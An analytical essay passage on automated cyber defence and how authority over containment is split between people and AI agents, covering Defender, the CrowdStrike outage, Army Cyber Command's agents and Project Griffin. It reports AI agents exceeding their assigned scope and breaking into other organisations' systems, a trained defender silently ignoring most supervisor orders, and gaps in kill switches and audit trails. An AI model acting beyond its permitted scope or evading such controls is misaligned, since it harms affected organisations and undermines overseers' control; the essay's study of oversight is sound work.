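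These surveys record what people believe about their systems, which varies with rank. In Darktrace's survey, 18 per cent of chief information security officers said that their AI could act independently, compared with 9 per cent of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that the executives are overconfident. Some analysts may also not know what the software is allowed to do, particularly if it came switched on as part of a larger product. Anyone who has misread Defender's "semi" level would wrongly answer "with human approval".

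Experience gives some reason for caution. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports on another SANS survey, of 536 IT and security professionals, in which 63 per cent described significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. False positives were among the main complaints. However, the figure covers AI tools in general, most of which probably lack anything like Microsoft's 99 per cent threshold.

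### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

The best-known failure of automatic defence software occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed their Windows computers. The failure did not involve containment. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, and reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines.

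The update contained patterns of suspicious behaviour that CrowdStrike's engineers had prepared for the software to look for, so the shutdown of these computers was not a learned model's decision. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the patterns as separate from the AI in its product.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in counting. A definition file specified 21 pieces of information about each event, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier pattern accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the software never had to read it. One of the new patterns required a particular value there. When the software tried to read the missing item, it read past the end of the list into other memory. Because part of the software runs inside the core of Windows,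 the whole computer crashed. An automatic checker had approved the pattern on the assumption that all 21 items would be supplied.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached the affected computers at an average rate of more than 100,000 a minute. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to pattern updates, which the company sent out quickly so that customers could detect new methods of attack. Computers at a hospital that had deliberately kept an older version could still crash if that version was recent enough to contain the flaw.

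Withdrawing the file also did not revive the computers that had crashed. By CrowdStrike's count, it took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors to come back online. A wrongly isolated computer is much easier to restore, because it still works and is still connected to the security service.

Automatic containment could nevertheless fail on a similar scale. If a vendor released a detector that mistook a common payroll program for ransomware, the detector might disable accounts at thousands of organisations before anyone understood why. An intruder who learned to imitate the activity that triggers the detector could cause the same response deliberately. The detector's average monthly precision would not reveal the problem in time, because the mistakes would all occur within the same hour.

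Staged release is the obvious protection against faulty updates. CrowdStrike now sends pattern updates to a small group first, watches for crashes and false alarms, and then widens the release. It also lets customers decide when and where to install the updates. Microsoft describes a similar process for its detectors. However, computers in the last group wait longest for protection against a new attack. For most new attacks, a few hours' delay seems acceptable to avoid another outage like the one in July 2024, but it would have been far too long for a worm like Slammer.

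### What live networks reveal and conceal

Live use has shown, as the simulated contests could not, that organisations will let software cut off real computers and disable real people's accounts in large numbers, and will keep using it. It has also exposed problems that contest designers had not thought to include, such as the program that switches disabled accounts back on, or a setting whose name suggests that it requires approval when it may not.

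But it is much harder to tell on a live network whether a containment was right. In DARPA's 2001 experiment, the researchers could run the same attack with and without automatic response, whereas QNET could not replay its incident. If Defender isolates a computer and nothing more happens, the isolation may have stopped the attack, the attack may have been about to fail anyway, or the alarm may have been false. A busy analyst may release the computer without working out which.

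The vendors are best placed to find out, because they see containments across thousands of networks while each customer sees only a few. Microsoft and Darktrace could publish how many containments their customers reverse, how long each one lasted, and how often an intruder is later found on a machine the software had left alone. The count of reversals would miss some mistakes, such as an account disabled while its owner was on leave, but it would give the depot's officer a better basis for choosing between approval and full autonomy than the vendor's own precision figure.

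## US Army Cyber Command's AI agents in 2026

US Army Cyber Command operates and defends the Army's part of the Pentagon's worldwide network, and in April 2026 it began building AI agents to help. It also uses agents in offensive operations, which are a separate subject. Microsoft's engineers decide how sure Defender must be before it cuts off a customer's computer, but an army has good reason to set that threshold itself, because its officers know which server a convoy depends on and have to answer for the result.

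Most of the public information about these agents comes from speeches and interviews given by the people in charge of them. These are good sources on who is supposed to hold authority, but much weaker ones on how well the agents work.

### Agents with job descriptions

Task Force Lexington builds the agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026), it has eight to ten military and civilian members under a lieutenant colonel. It created and trained its first agents in about 45 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed the task force in August.

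Each agent fills a work role that already exists for people. It might be a data engineer or a host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), Eubank says that each agent has a job qualification record, as a soldier would, and that the task force trains it for the role before it goes on a mission "with a human watching". When it makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it retrains.

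By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day, and other agents that played the attacker. MeriTalk (2026) reports that by October the task force was still mapping out the posts in an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, modelled on the units that hunt for intruders on military networks.

Giving agents human jobs makes them easier to supervise, because a supervisor knows what a host analyst should be doing and may notice when an agent in that role does something else. The role also helps determine which permissions to withhold. For example, an agent that examines the depot's computers for intruders does not need to delete accounts.

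But a qualification test is weaker evidence about software than about a soldier. The test samples only a few skills, but a person who passes usually has related ones, such as the sense to ask for help when all the fuel orders vanish. An agent may pass without them. In earlier tests, language models judged alerts well when given the evidence, but much worse when they had to search for it. A qualification test could easily supply evidence that the agent would have to search for on the job.

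Retraining raises a similar problem because changing software to correct one error can cause others, whereas a soldier who learns from a mistake can normally still do the rest of the job. Eubank does not specify whether retraining alters the model itself or only its instructions and its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools and limits. Either way, the qualification applies to the earlier version. The safe rule would be to repeat the whole test after each change, but Eubank's description does not include this step.

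Eubank also said that the command had "purposely" avoided the most advanced commercial models because of their running costs and a lack of governance. Published results for models such as Claude or GPT-5 are therefore a poor guide to how the Army's agents perform.

### What Eubank means by "in the loop"

In August, Eubank said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the command had not let any agent assume risk on its own behalf. He described people as "in and on the loop". In October he went further and said that all work had a human in the loop.

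Under the definitions used here, a human in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. Eubank seems to use the term more loosely. He told the October audience that every machine team "checks in with the human team daily" and that people check its work. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* describes people reviewing an agent's output before directing it to its next assignment. Approval then comes between tasks, so how much control people have depends on how much an agent can do within one task.

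The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, uses yet another definition of a human-in-the-loop system, as one in which "a human initiates actions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A soldier who starts an agent in the morning would meet this definition all day without approving anything the agent does.

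A daily check may be enough for an agent that only reads logs. It can search the depot's computers overnight without interrupting anyone's work, and a soldier can read its findings the next morning. Checking only once a day would be reckless for an agent that could cut off the fuel-order server at 2 a.m.

Agents still create some risk when they search, even without the authority to accept risk, because people are less likely to examine a server that an agent has reported clean. Eubank's rule determines who is responsible for the agents' mistakes, but it does not limit how many they make.

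### The board that releases tasks

Ceder, a reporter for *Military Times*, writes that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task without human intervention. The board may have started with more modest work, as Roman (2025), writing in *Forging the Future* as the command's head of public affairs, described an AI Governance Board that first oversaw a program for reviewing documents.

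Deciding task by task is sensible, for the same reason that the depot would limit which alerts an agent may close. But neither Ceder nor Roman gives the board's criteria, such as how many supervised runs an agent must complete or what error rate is acceptable.

Those criteria matter because a clean record can be less reassuring than it sounds. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, which summarises reports by other outlets, quotes Eubank as saying that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of making a serious mistake each time it does a task. The chance that it completes *n* independent runs without one is

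(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, this comes to about 5 per cent. After 300 clean runs, an error rate of 1 per cent would be unlikely but possible. At that rate, an agent that did the task 200 times a day would make two serious mistakes a day on average. To lower this bound to 0.1 per cent, the board would need about 3,000 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. The agents began in a sandbox, an isolated practice network, and gradually moved onto the Army's network. An intruder would try to create conditions that the agents had not encountered on either network.

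Eubank has asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Roman's article described the command's earlier, slower roadmap, which would reach "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". But in April 2026, Eubank said that AI developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The board should be as ready to tighten the guardrails as to loosen them, particularly after retraining.

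### Two days instead of six months

Eubank claims that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a smaller claim from November. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

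Both men were describing their own organisations' tools. Neither report explains exactly what the work was, whether the agent did it as well as a person, or how long people spent checking it. The officer's six months may also have included other duties and waiting for data.

Checking the results could cancel much of the speedup. Six months is roughly 125 working days, so doing the work in two days would be about 60 times faster. If an officer needed a tenth of the original time to check the result, the total would be 14.5 days, which is less than nine times faster. If checking meant redoing the work, there would be no speedup.

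As the agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the time each task takes, and it becomes more tempting to drop it. Reviewing only a sample of the results would be a reasonable compromise for a search of old logs, but much harder to justify for actions that interrupt someone's work.

### Project Griffin

The agents of Task Force Lexington mostly search, analyse and report. Project Griffin aims to build a system that also responds. The project grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, described in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Executives from 14 technology companies considered a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027, in which an enemy's AI launched repeated waves of attacks that adapted faster than people could respond.

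The exercise was a seminar in which executives offered suggestions and officers questioned them. It assumed the enemy's speed, so it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen or whether an automatic defence would stop them.

Afterwards the Army chose three projects. Griffin would respond to attacks, a second project would use agents to deceive intruders, and a third would have agents assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

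Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the Army's request for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It would take in alerts from many sources, separate real threats from false positives, and act, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic. It would open or update a service ticket for every action.

IRON would act through the Army's existing security tools. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), these could include Microsoft Defender, and the permitted actions fall into seven groups, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. Administrators in the Army and the Pentagon would be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds for different levels of response. They could therefore require more certainty on the night a convoy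 leaves, whereas Defender's minimum confidence level is fixed.

The Army calls IRON autonomous, but if people write its policies, thresholds and permitted responses beforehand, it is closer to an autonomic defence in which AI judges whether the conditions for a response have been met.

The solicitation asks for three safeguards, and each has a gap:

- A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. It could not stop an action that had already finished, and a firewall block may take less than a second.
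- An "undo" function would reverse commands. As with Defender, it could not recover the work lost in the meantime.
- An audit trail would record every action. An attack that IRON mistook for a false positive might lead to no action and so leave no ticket.

The Army could close the third gap by requiring a record of every dismissed alert and having people check a sample. It should also test the kill switch while the system is busy. In a simulator described earlier, a trained defender carried out little more than a third of a supervisor's orders, and nothing warned the supervisor that the rest had failed.

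### The awards, and how well the Army detects attacks

The solicitation was open for about a week and drew 108 submissions. The Army narrowed these to ten companies and planned to announce two awards on 16 October. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* names Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology as the winners, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million. Amazon Web Services also attended the April exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The sum is small for a military programme and pays for developing a capability, not for defending the whole network.

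Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the secretary of the Army, said that these awards cover the "take action" part of Griffin. The system would respond within limits set by a human operator, or together with one. He had gone a little further in August, when he said in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* that agents would respond with an operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions.

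Any automatic response depends on good detection. The Army already uses a monitoring platform called Panoptic Junction, which identifies the most vulnerable parts of a system and directs monitoring tools to them. Roman reported that the prototype had an 87 per cent success rate in detecting malicious activity, and Pugh put the rate at roughly 90 per cent in October 2026. Neither gave a false-alarm rate.

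Without that rate, the figure is little help in deciding whether software should act. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of the 100,000 events on a network each day are hostile and the platform detects nine of them, a detection rate of 90 per cent. If it also flags one in every 1,000 harmless events, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, but if it flags one in 100,000, it raises about one. Analysts could probably sort through the roughly 109 alerts in the first case, but software that isolated a computer for each one would do a great deal of damage. IRON would have to filter out nearly all of the false alarms before acting.

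IRON would also be a target. An intruder who took control of it could use the Army's own permissions to cut off servers. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would make the network easier to attack. In April, Eubank had said the command was at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend the AI it uses.

### Who accepts the risk

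To accept a risk for a network, someone with authority has to judge that the mission is worth the possible damage and answer for that decision. If the depot keeps an infected server running for the convoy, a technician can estimate the chance that the infection will spread, but a commander has to decide whether the convoy is worth that risk.

Eubank said he and his staff meet every day to set limits for the agents and ask whether a person or an agent should respond to each risk. After the April exercise, he told his team to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". Pugh suggested that the degree of human involvement could depend on the situation, with a different appetite for risk in wartime.

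This is reasonable, but war does not automatically favour letting machines act alone. As with Defender's containments, acting at once is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than false alarms cause. War might make an attack on the fuel orders ten times as damaging, but if it also makes wrongly cutting off those orders ten times as damaging, the balance stays the same. The case for autonomy becomes stronger if war increases the harm from waiting by more than the harm from false alarms, for example because so many attacks arrive at once that each request waits an hour for an officer. But false alarms may also become more common as units move and their traffic changes. A commander would need estimates of all these effects before changing the limits.

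Eubank's rule is stricter than the design by NATO's research group, described earlier, but his public statements leave open what an agent should do during an attack if the person who must approve its response does not answer. The NATO group's agent asks headquarters about a risky action and decides for itself if nobody replies. That design is a researchers' proposal for vehicles that lose contact, and it does not bind the alliance or its members.

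### Directive 3000.09 and its exception

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, does not settle these questions. Its January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to be shown to be reliable and effective under realistic conditions. But the directive's first listed exclusion is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so neither requirement applies to IRON.

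CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the version of the directive before the 2023 text also exempted cyber weapons, and that the directive never required a human in the loop, even for the weapons it covered. Eubank's rule is therefore stricter than the directive, but it is the command's own practice, and the command could relax it without a change to the directive.

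In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. During those 90 days, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The important question for cyber defence is whether any new text keeps the exception.

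There is a good argument for keeping it, because blocking a suspicious connection is not much like firing a missile, and a senior review of every defensive program would take far too long. But the Army could voluntarily adopt the requirement for realistic testing, which would suit a system like IRON well.

### How the work divides by command function

The agents have gone furthest in helping people understand what is happening. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an account from inside the command, describes NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, which let soldiers query the Army's huge store of network data in ordinary language and turn the results into briefings. Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the system, says it moves the soldier from searching for a threat to "assessing an already-identified threat" and deciding how to intercept it.

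| Command function | What agents do, or would do under Griffin | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Organise | Fill the roles they receive | Define the roles, set the limits and decide which tasks need supervision |
| Understand | Search the network, find possible threats and summarise them | Judge what a threat means for the mission |
| Plan | IRON would match a response to the situation | Write the policies and the list of permitted responses |
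| Decide | IRON would decide to act once an alert passed a threshold | Accept operational risk and set the thresholds |
| Direct | IRON would send commands to the security tools | Give the agents their missions, stop pending actions and undo commands |
| Monitor | IRON would record each action | Check the agents' work, correct mistakes and arrange retraining |

Griffin would change "decide" the most. Officers now consider suspicious logins one at a time. With Griffin, they would instead set one confidence threshold for all of them, without knowing which server it would affect. Like the triage agents, NimbusAI influences an officer's decisions through the threats it finds and misses.

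### The officials' case for moving faster

Pugh argued in October that the Army cannot "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", since hostile users will adopt it whatever the Army does. Army Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said that adversaries already work at machine speed while the Army works at human speed. In March, the White House had promised rapid adoption of AI agents for defending networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Pugh also wants dedicated funding for the work because the command's operating budget alone cannot cover it, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says* (2026).

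The case for agents that search and summarise is strong. The Army's sensors produce more data than its analysts can read, so even imperfect agents are useful because the data would often go unread otherwise. A person can usually check the agents' findings before they lead to any change on the network.

The case is weaker for agents that act. Attackers will use AI, which is a reason to want a fast defence but not evidence that this one is accurate. The detection rates and time savings all come from people within the military, and the officials' public statements describe no independent evaluation. The statements also don't give the share of work that human checkers had to correct or the number of harmless events that the agents flagged.

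The command has some reason to keep the agents' mistakes secret, because a list of them would help an intruder. It could still share the error figures with outside evaluators in confidence and publish their conclusions. Its daily checks should already produce much of the data, if someone records each correction.

For the first months of the Griffin pilot, IRON could propose actions without carrying them out, while analysts handled the same alerts without seeing its proposals. The Army could then count how often IRON would have cut off a healthy computer, and how often it would have stopped an attack before the analysts did. This would delay automatic response by a few months, but it would give the governance board measured error rates for deciding which actions IRON may take automatically.

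## Proposals for dividing authority between people and machines

The Army could run a pilot to measure how often IRON is wrong, but it would still have to choose how many mistakes to accept and who should decide when the software is unsure. There are at least four proposals for dividing that authority. The machine could make the whole decision in a narrow class of urgent cases. People could supervise subsystems that control themselves. The machine could have less authority over actions that are harder to undo and have wider effects. Or designers could try to make networks, and the machines that defend them, clear enough for commanders to understand and redirect.

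### The argument from speed

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, argues for letting machines decide alone in some cyber cases. It describes fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the loop still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision, so an enemy that lets machines decide will be far quicker.

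The essay would leave people in charge of most military work, including logistics, and it treats lethal weapons as a harder question. Its case for cyber defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some attacks do serious harm before a person can consider and approve a response.
2. Software can respond before most of that harm occurs.
3. Software is right often enough that its mistakes cost less than the delay would.
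4. Against those attacks, software should therefore act without waiting for approval.

The conclusion follows only for attacks that meet all three conditions. Evidence about fast attackers supports only the first premise. A defender also does not have to match the attacker's pace at every step, since it only has to break the attack once before serious harm occurs.

The essay relies heavily on the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first attack to use it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The projection for 2028 is one minute.

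These figures describe how quickly attackers prepare, so they bear mainly on patching. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, compares the time defenders take to fix a flaw with the time attackers take to exploit it. In a simplified version for a flaw that has just become public, an organisation is exposed if

*Y* + *Z* > *A*

where *Y* is the time to write a patch, *Z* the time to install it and *A* the time attackers need to build a working attack. Ko cites 2018 figures in which *Z* alone averaged 39 days. If an officer's approval accounts for one hour of that, removing the officer shortens the delay by about 0.1 per cent. Much of the rest comes from systems that depend on one another and that nobody dares to switch off. But if software could write, test and install a patch in ten minutes, an hour's wait for approval would be most of the delay, and the essay's argument would be much stronger.

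If the depot's software had full authority to decide, it would cut off the fuel-order server as soon as it classified activity as ransomware encrypting files. This would save the backups in a real attack, but it would also cut off the server during the clumsy database upgrade, because nobody would phone the technician first. The software also has to determine which cases are urgent, so an intruder who can make a case look urgent can remove the person from the decision. Cutting off this server is both a cyber decision and a logistics decision, and the essay would leave logistics decisions to people.

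### Attacks that outrun people and attacks that leave hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, provides better evidence about attacks in progress. It lets the models act on their own in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges in the AI Security Institute (AISI) test, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It finished a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos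 Test* reports that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and that AISI could not say for sure how the model would fare against a well-defended system.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results in December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

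A break-in like the ones on Zero Energy leaves time to telephone several people before responding. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Slammer worm, however, reached most of its victims in ten minutes, which was too fast for a person to approve a response in time.

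But someone has to notice it. If an attack takes *T* hours and the first useful alert comes after a fraction *f* of it, the time left is

(1 − *f*) × *T*

If an attack lasts 15.4 hours (*T*), an alert halfway through leaves 7.7 hours to respond. An alert when 1% of the attack remains leaves about nine minutes, which may not be enough time to wake the duty officer. Early detection therefore matters as much to human control as any rule about approval.

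Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, so the results don't show how often detection would come early. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that they give no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. Still, the models defeated the automatic protection, which should worry anyone who wants to rely on such protection alone.

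Defenders may also have less time. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and in an earlier AISI test GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a problem that might take an expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. A better-known trend, the growing length of the cyber tasks models can complete, shows that models can do more but not that defenders have less time, because AISI compares these tasks with the work of human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models beat that trend.

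Incident responders at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a criminal used AI agents to breach a company's network. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* estimates that the same work would normally take several teams of people about two weeks. The evidence that AI was used comes partly from the attacker, who claimed it while negotiating the ransom. If the estimate is roughly right, companies can no longer count on having two weeks to discover an intruder.

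More attackers will probably have such tools soon. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. This could make it harder to rely on human approval even if each attack is slow, because a duty officer who can think carefully about one incident in a night may not be able to do so for thirty.

It makes sense to divide authority according to the stage of an attack. While an intruder explores the network, a person can usually approve the response if the software raises the alarm early. Once ransomware starts encrypting files, only software is quick enough to save most of them.

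### A rule for acting without approval

Suppose the depot's software suspects an attack on the fuel-order server. It can cut the server off now or wait ten minutes for the duty officer. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *h* the harm avoided by not waiting, and *c* the cost of cutting off the server wrongly. The software should act without approval if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is the same as requiring that

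*p* > *c* ÷ (*h* + *c*)

The harm *h* includes only the damage that would happen during those ten minutes and that acting at once would prevent. It is easy to overstate *h* by including everything the attacker might eventually do. The rule also assumes that the officer would make the right decision after the wait.

In this example, two suspected attacks have the same invented probability of 75 per cent. In one, a program seems to be encrypting files and will reach the backups within minutes. In the other, an intruder seems to be copying the fuel orders slowly, perhaps for weeks already. The standby server is running, so wrongly cutting off the main one loses only 4 points.

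| Illustrative case | *h* | *c* | *p* × *h* | (1 − *p*) × *c* | Lowest *p* for acting alone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast encryption | 20 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 17% | Cut off the server |
| Slow copying | 0.5 | 4 | 0.375 | 1 | 89% | Ask the officer |

The software assigns the same confidence to both detections and would take the same action, with the same drawbacks. Whether it should act without asking differs only because a ten-minute delay matters a great deal in the ransomware attack and very little in the copying. The copying may eventually do more damage than the ransomware, which makes a good response important but doesn't justify acting without asking.

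The rule's weak point is *p*, because the software's estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. In the earlier two-alert example, the controller reached 75 per cent by counting the same evidence twice, when the true figure was closer to 20. If the estimates were right on average, uncertainty about any one of them would not affect the rule, since the expected costs depend only on the average.

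With fast encryption and a working standby, that error happens not to matter. At 20 per cent, cutting off the server has an expected gain of 4 and an expected harm of 3.2, so it is still right, though only just. Now suppose the standby is out for repair and a wrong action does 40 units of harm. The harm avoided stays about the same, because real ransomware would stop the fuel orders anyway, but the software now needs to be at least 67 per cent sure. At 75 per cent it acts, with an expected gain of 15 and an expected harm of 10. At 20 per cent the expected gain is 4 and the expected harm is 32, so acting would be a bad mistake.

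A cautious depot could require the rule to hold at the lowest plausible value of *p* rather than at the best estimate. If that value were 50 per cent, the software would still act alone when the standby was running (10 against 2), but would ask a person when it was not (10 against 20). The software would therefore sometimes wait during a real attack, which seems acceptable for the few servers that nobody can replace.

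### People above subsystems that control themselves

In *Preparing for a Future of Critical Infrastructure under Autonomic Control*, Oehmen and Clements propose that subsystems handle fast threats themselves, while people supervise the whole system and make strategic decisions at a pace that suits human thinking. People would rely on the machines' explanations of their actions, and could override a subsystem to serve a larger aim, such as getting orders to a convoy.

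The same laboratory had already worked out a design along these lines. Haack, Fink and colleagues, in *Ant-Based Cyber Security*, describe a hierarchy with human supervisors at the top and three kinds of software agent below them:

- A Sergeant turns the supervisors' guidance into policy for one organisation's network.
- A Sentinel protects a single computer, or a group of similar ones.
- Sensors move from computer to computer, each looking for its own small set of warning signs.

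A Sensor that finds something useful leaves a digital trail that attracts others, much as ants leave a scent trail to food. At the depot, one Sensor might find an unusual number of open files on the fuel-order server. Others would follow its trail and report what they found. The Sentinel would combine their reports with the server's history and choose a response within the Sergeant's policy, which already includes the officer's instruction to keep fuel orders available.

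This would relieve the officer of hundreds of small decisions, but perhaps not of the difficult one. Sentinels refer decisions to people when the evidence is ambiguous, and the signs at the depot could mean either ransomware or an upgrade. The officer would still get a call at two in the morning, and someone would still have to decide what the Sentinel does until the officer answers.

The two accounts also differ on human override. Oehmen and Clements require it, whereas Haack and colleagues discourage direct control because it could interfere with the swarm's ability to adapt. Their concern is reasonable for the Sensors, which no person could usefully steer, but much less convincing for the server, where the officer may know about a convoy that no Sensor can detect.

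A more useful idea in the design is to set numerical limits on delegated authority. Haack and colleagues suggest limiting how much money a Sergeant may commit on its owner's behalf. Similarly, the depot's officer could decide during the day that the software may cut off at most two servers and delay fuel orders by at most fifteen minutes without asking.

### Authority that narrows with the consequences

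Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the company Dariel, proposes instead that software's authority depend on the action. In an interview with IT-Online, a South African technology news site, he suggests that software act with little or no approval when an action has limited impact and is easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop. Its authority would narrow as actions become harder to reverse, affect more of the network or change who has access to what. Some actions would need explicit approval, and others would be prohibited.

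The depot's list might look like this:

| Action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Collect logs, isolate the clerk's laptop | Act and report |
| Cut off the fuel-order server while the standby is running | Act and call the officer at once |
| Cut off the server with no standby | Ask first |
| Wipe the server or delete a backup | Never |

This is the most practical of the four proposals, partly because it depends less on *p*. Making an action easier to undo lowers *c*, and the worked example showed that when *c* is low, the rule still works even if the estimate is badly wrong. Buying a second standby could therefore justify more autonomy than buying a better detector.

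However, the list has to account for actions in combination. Isolating one laptop is a small step, but isolating forty in a minute closes the depot, even if each isolation is easy to reverse. The second row of the table is safe only if the standby has up-to-date orders and the convoy's drivers can reach the standby.

Slankamenac thinks an organisation might accept that 1 or 2 per cent of automatic actions are false positives, which someone then reverses by hand. An average can hide a much higher error rate on some machines. If the software isolated 900 laptops, 5 of them by mistake, and 100 servers, 15 of them by mistake, it would be wrong 2 per cent of the time overall but 15 per cent of the time on servers. The organisation would have to set a separate limit for each type of machine.

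Like the hard limits on trained defenders, his restrictions would be set outside the model, in the software's permissions, because a language model will probably obey a written instruction but might not. Events in 2026 support him. According to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026), AI developers reported that their own agents had exceeded their assigned scope during tests and broken into other organisations' systems, which led the NCSC to call for strong safeguards and real-time oversight.

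### Commanders who can understand and redirect

In *Cyber C2*, a paper from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) start from the view that commanders understand too little about cyberspace to control what happens in it. Networks have a vast number of interacting parts, small changes can transform them, and information moves through them faster than people can follow. They call these properties variety, malleability and velocity.

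To respond, a commander needs both *scrutability* and *agency*. Scrutability means having the models, tools and staff to make sense of the network, and agency is the ability to change it in a way that serves the mission. The paper uses "scrutability" mainly to mean understanding the environment, including one's own forces, rather than inspecting an AI system's reasoning. It still applies indirectly to defensive agents, because they are software and add to the complexity that the commander has to understand. For example, an officer may be unable to tell why an agent moved the fuel orders.

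Salmond and colleagues expect the pace of events to require machines to make decisions, at least at the lowest levels of control. They suggest giving each machine a bounded part of the network, small enough for it to understand. People would express their intent and the limits of the machine's authority in a form the machine can process. Like SARA's designers, they distinguish orders that specify steps from orders that state a goal, such as "keep the fuel orders available until the convoy has left". They associate goals with autonomous operations.

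At the depot, stating a goal makes it easier to adjust to changes than listing permitted responses would. When the convoy's departure moves from four o'clock to six, the officer changes one line, and the machine can replan everything that depends on it. But the goal leaves a lot unspecified. A machine could keep the orders available by leaving an infected server connected to the rest of the base, which the officer probably wouldn't want.

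Limiting the machine's scope also causes difficulties. If its part of the network ends at the depot's fence, it may have good information about the servers but none about the drivers who depend on them. If its scope includes the convoy and the bases the convoy supplies, the machine has far more to process, and anyone who supervises it has far more to understand. The officer has to cover whatever lies outside the boundary, and so needs to know where the boundary is.

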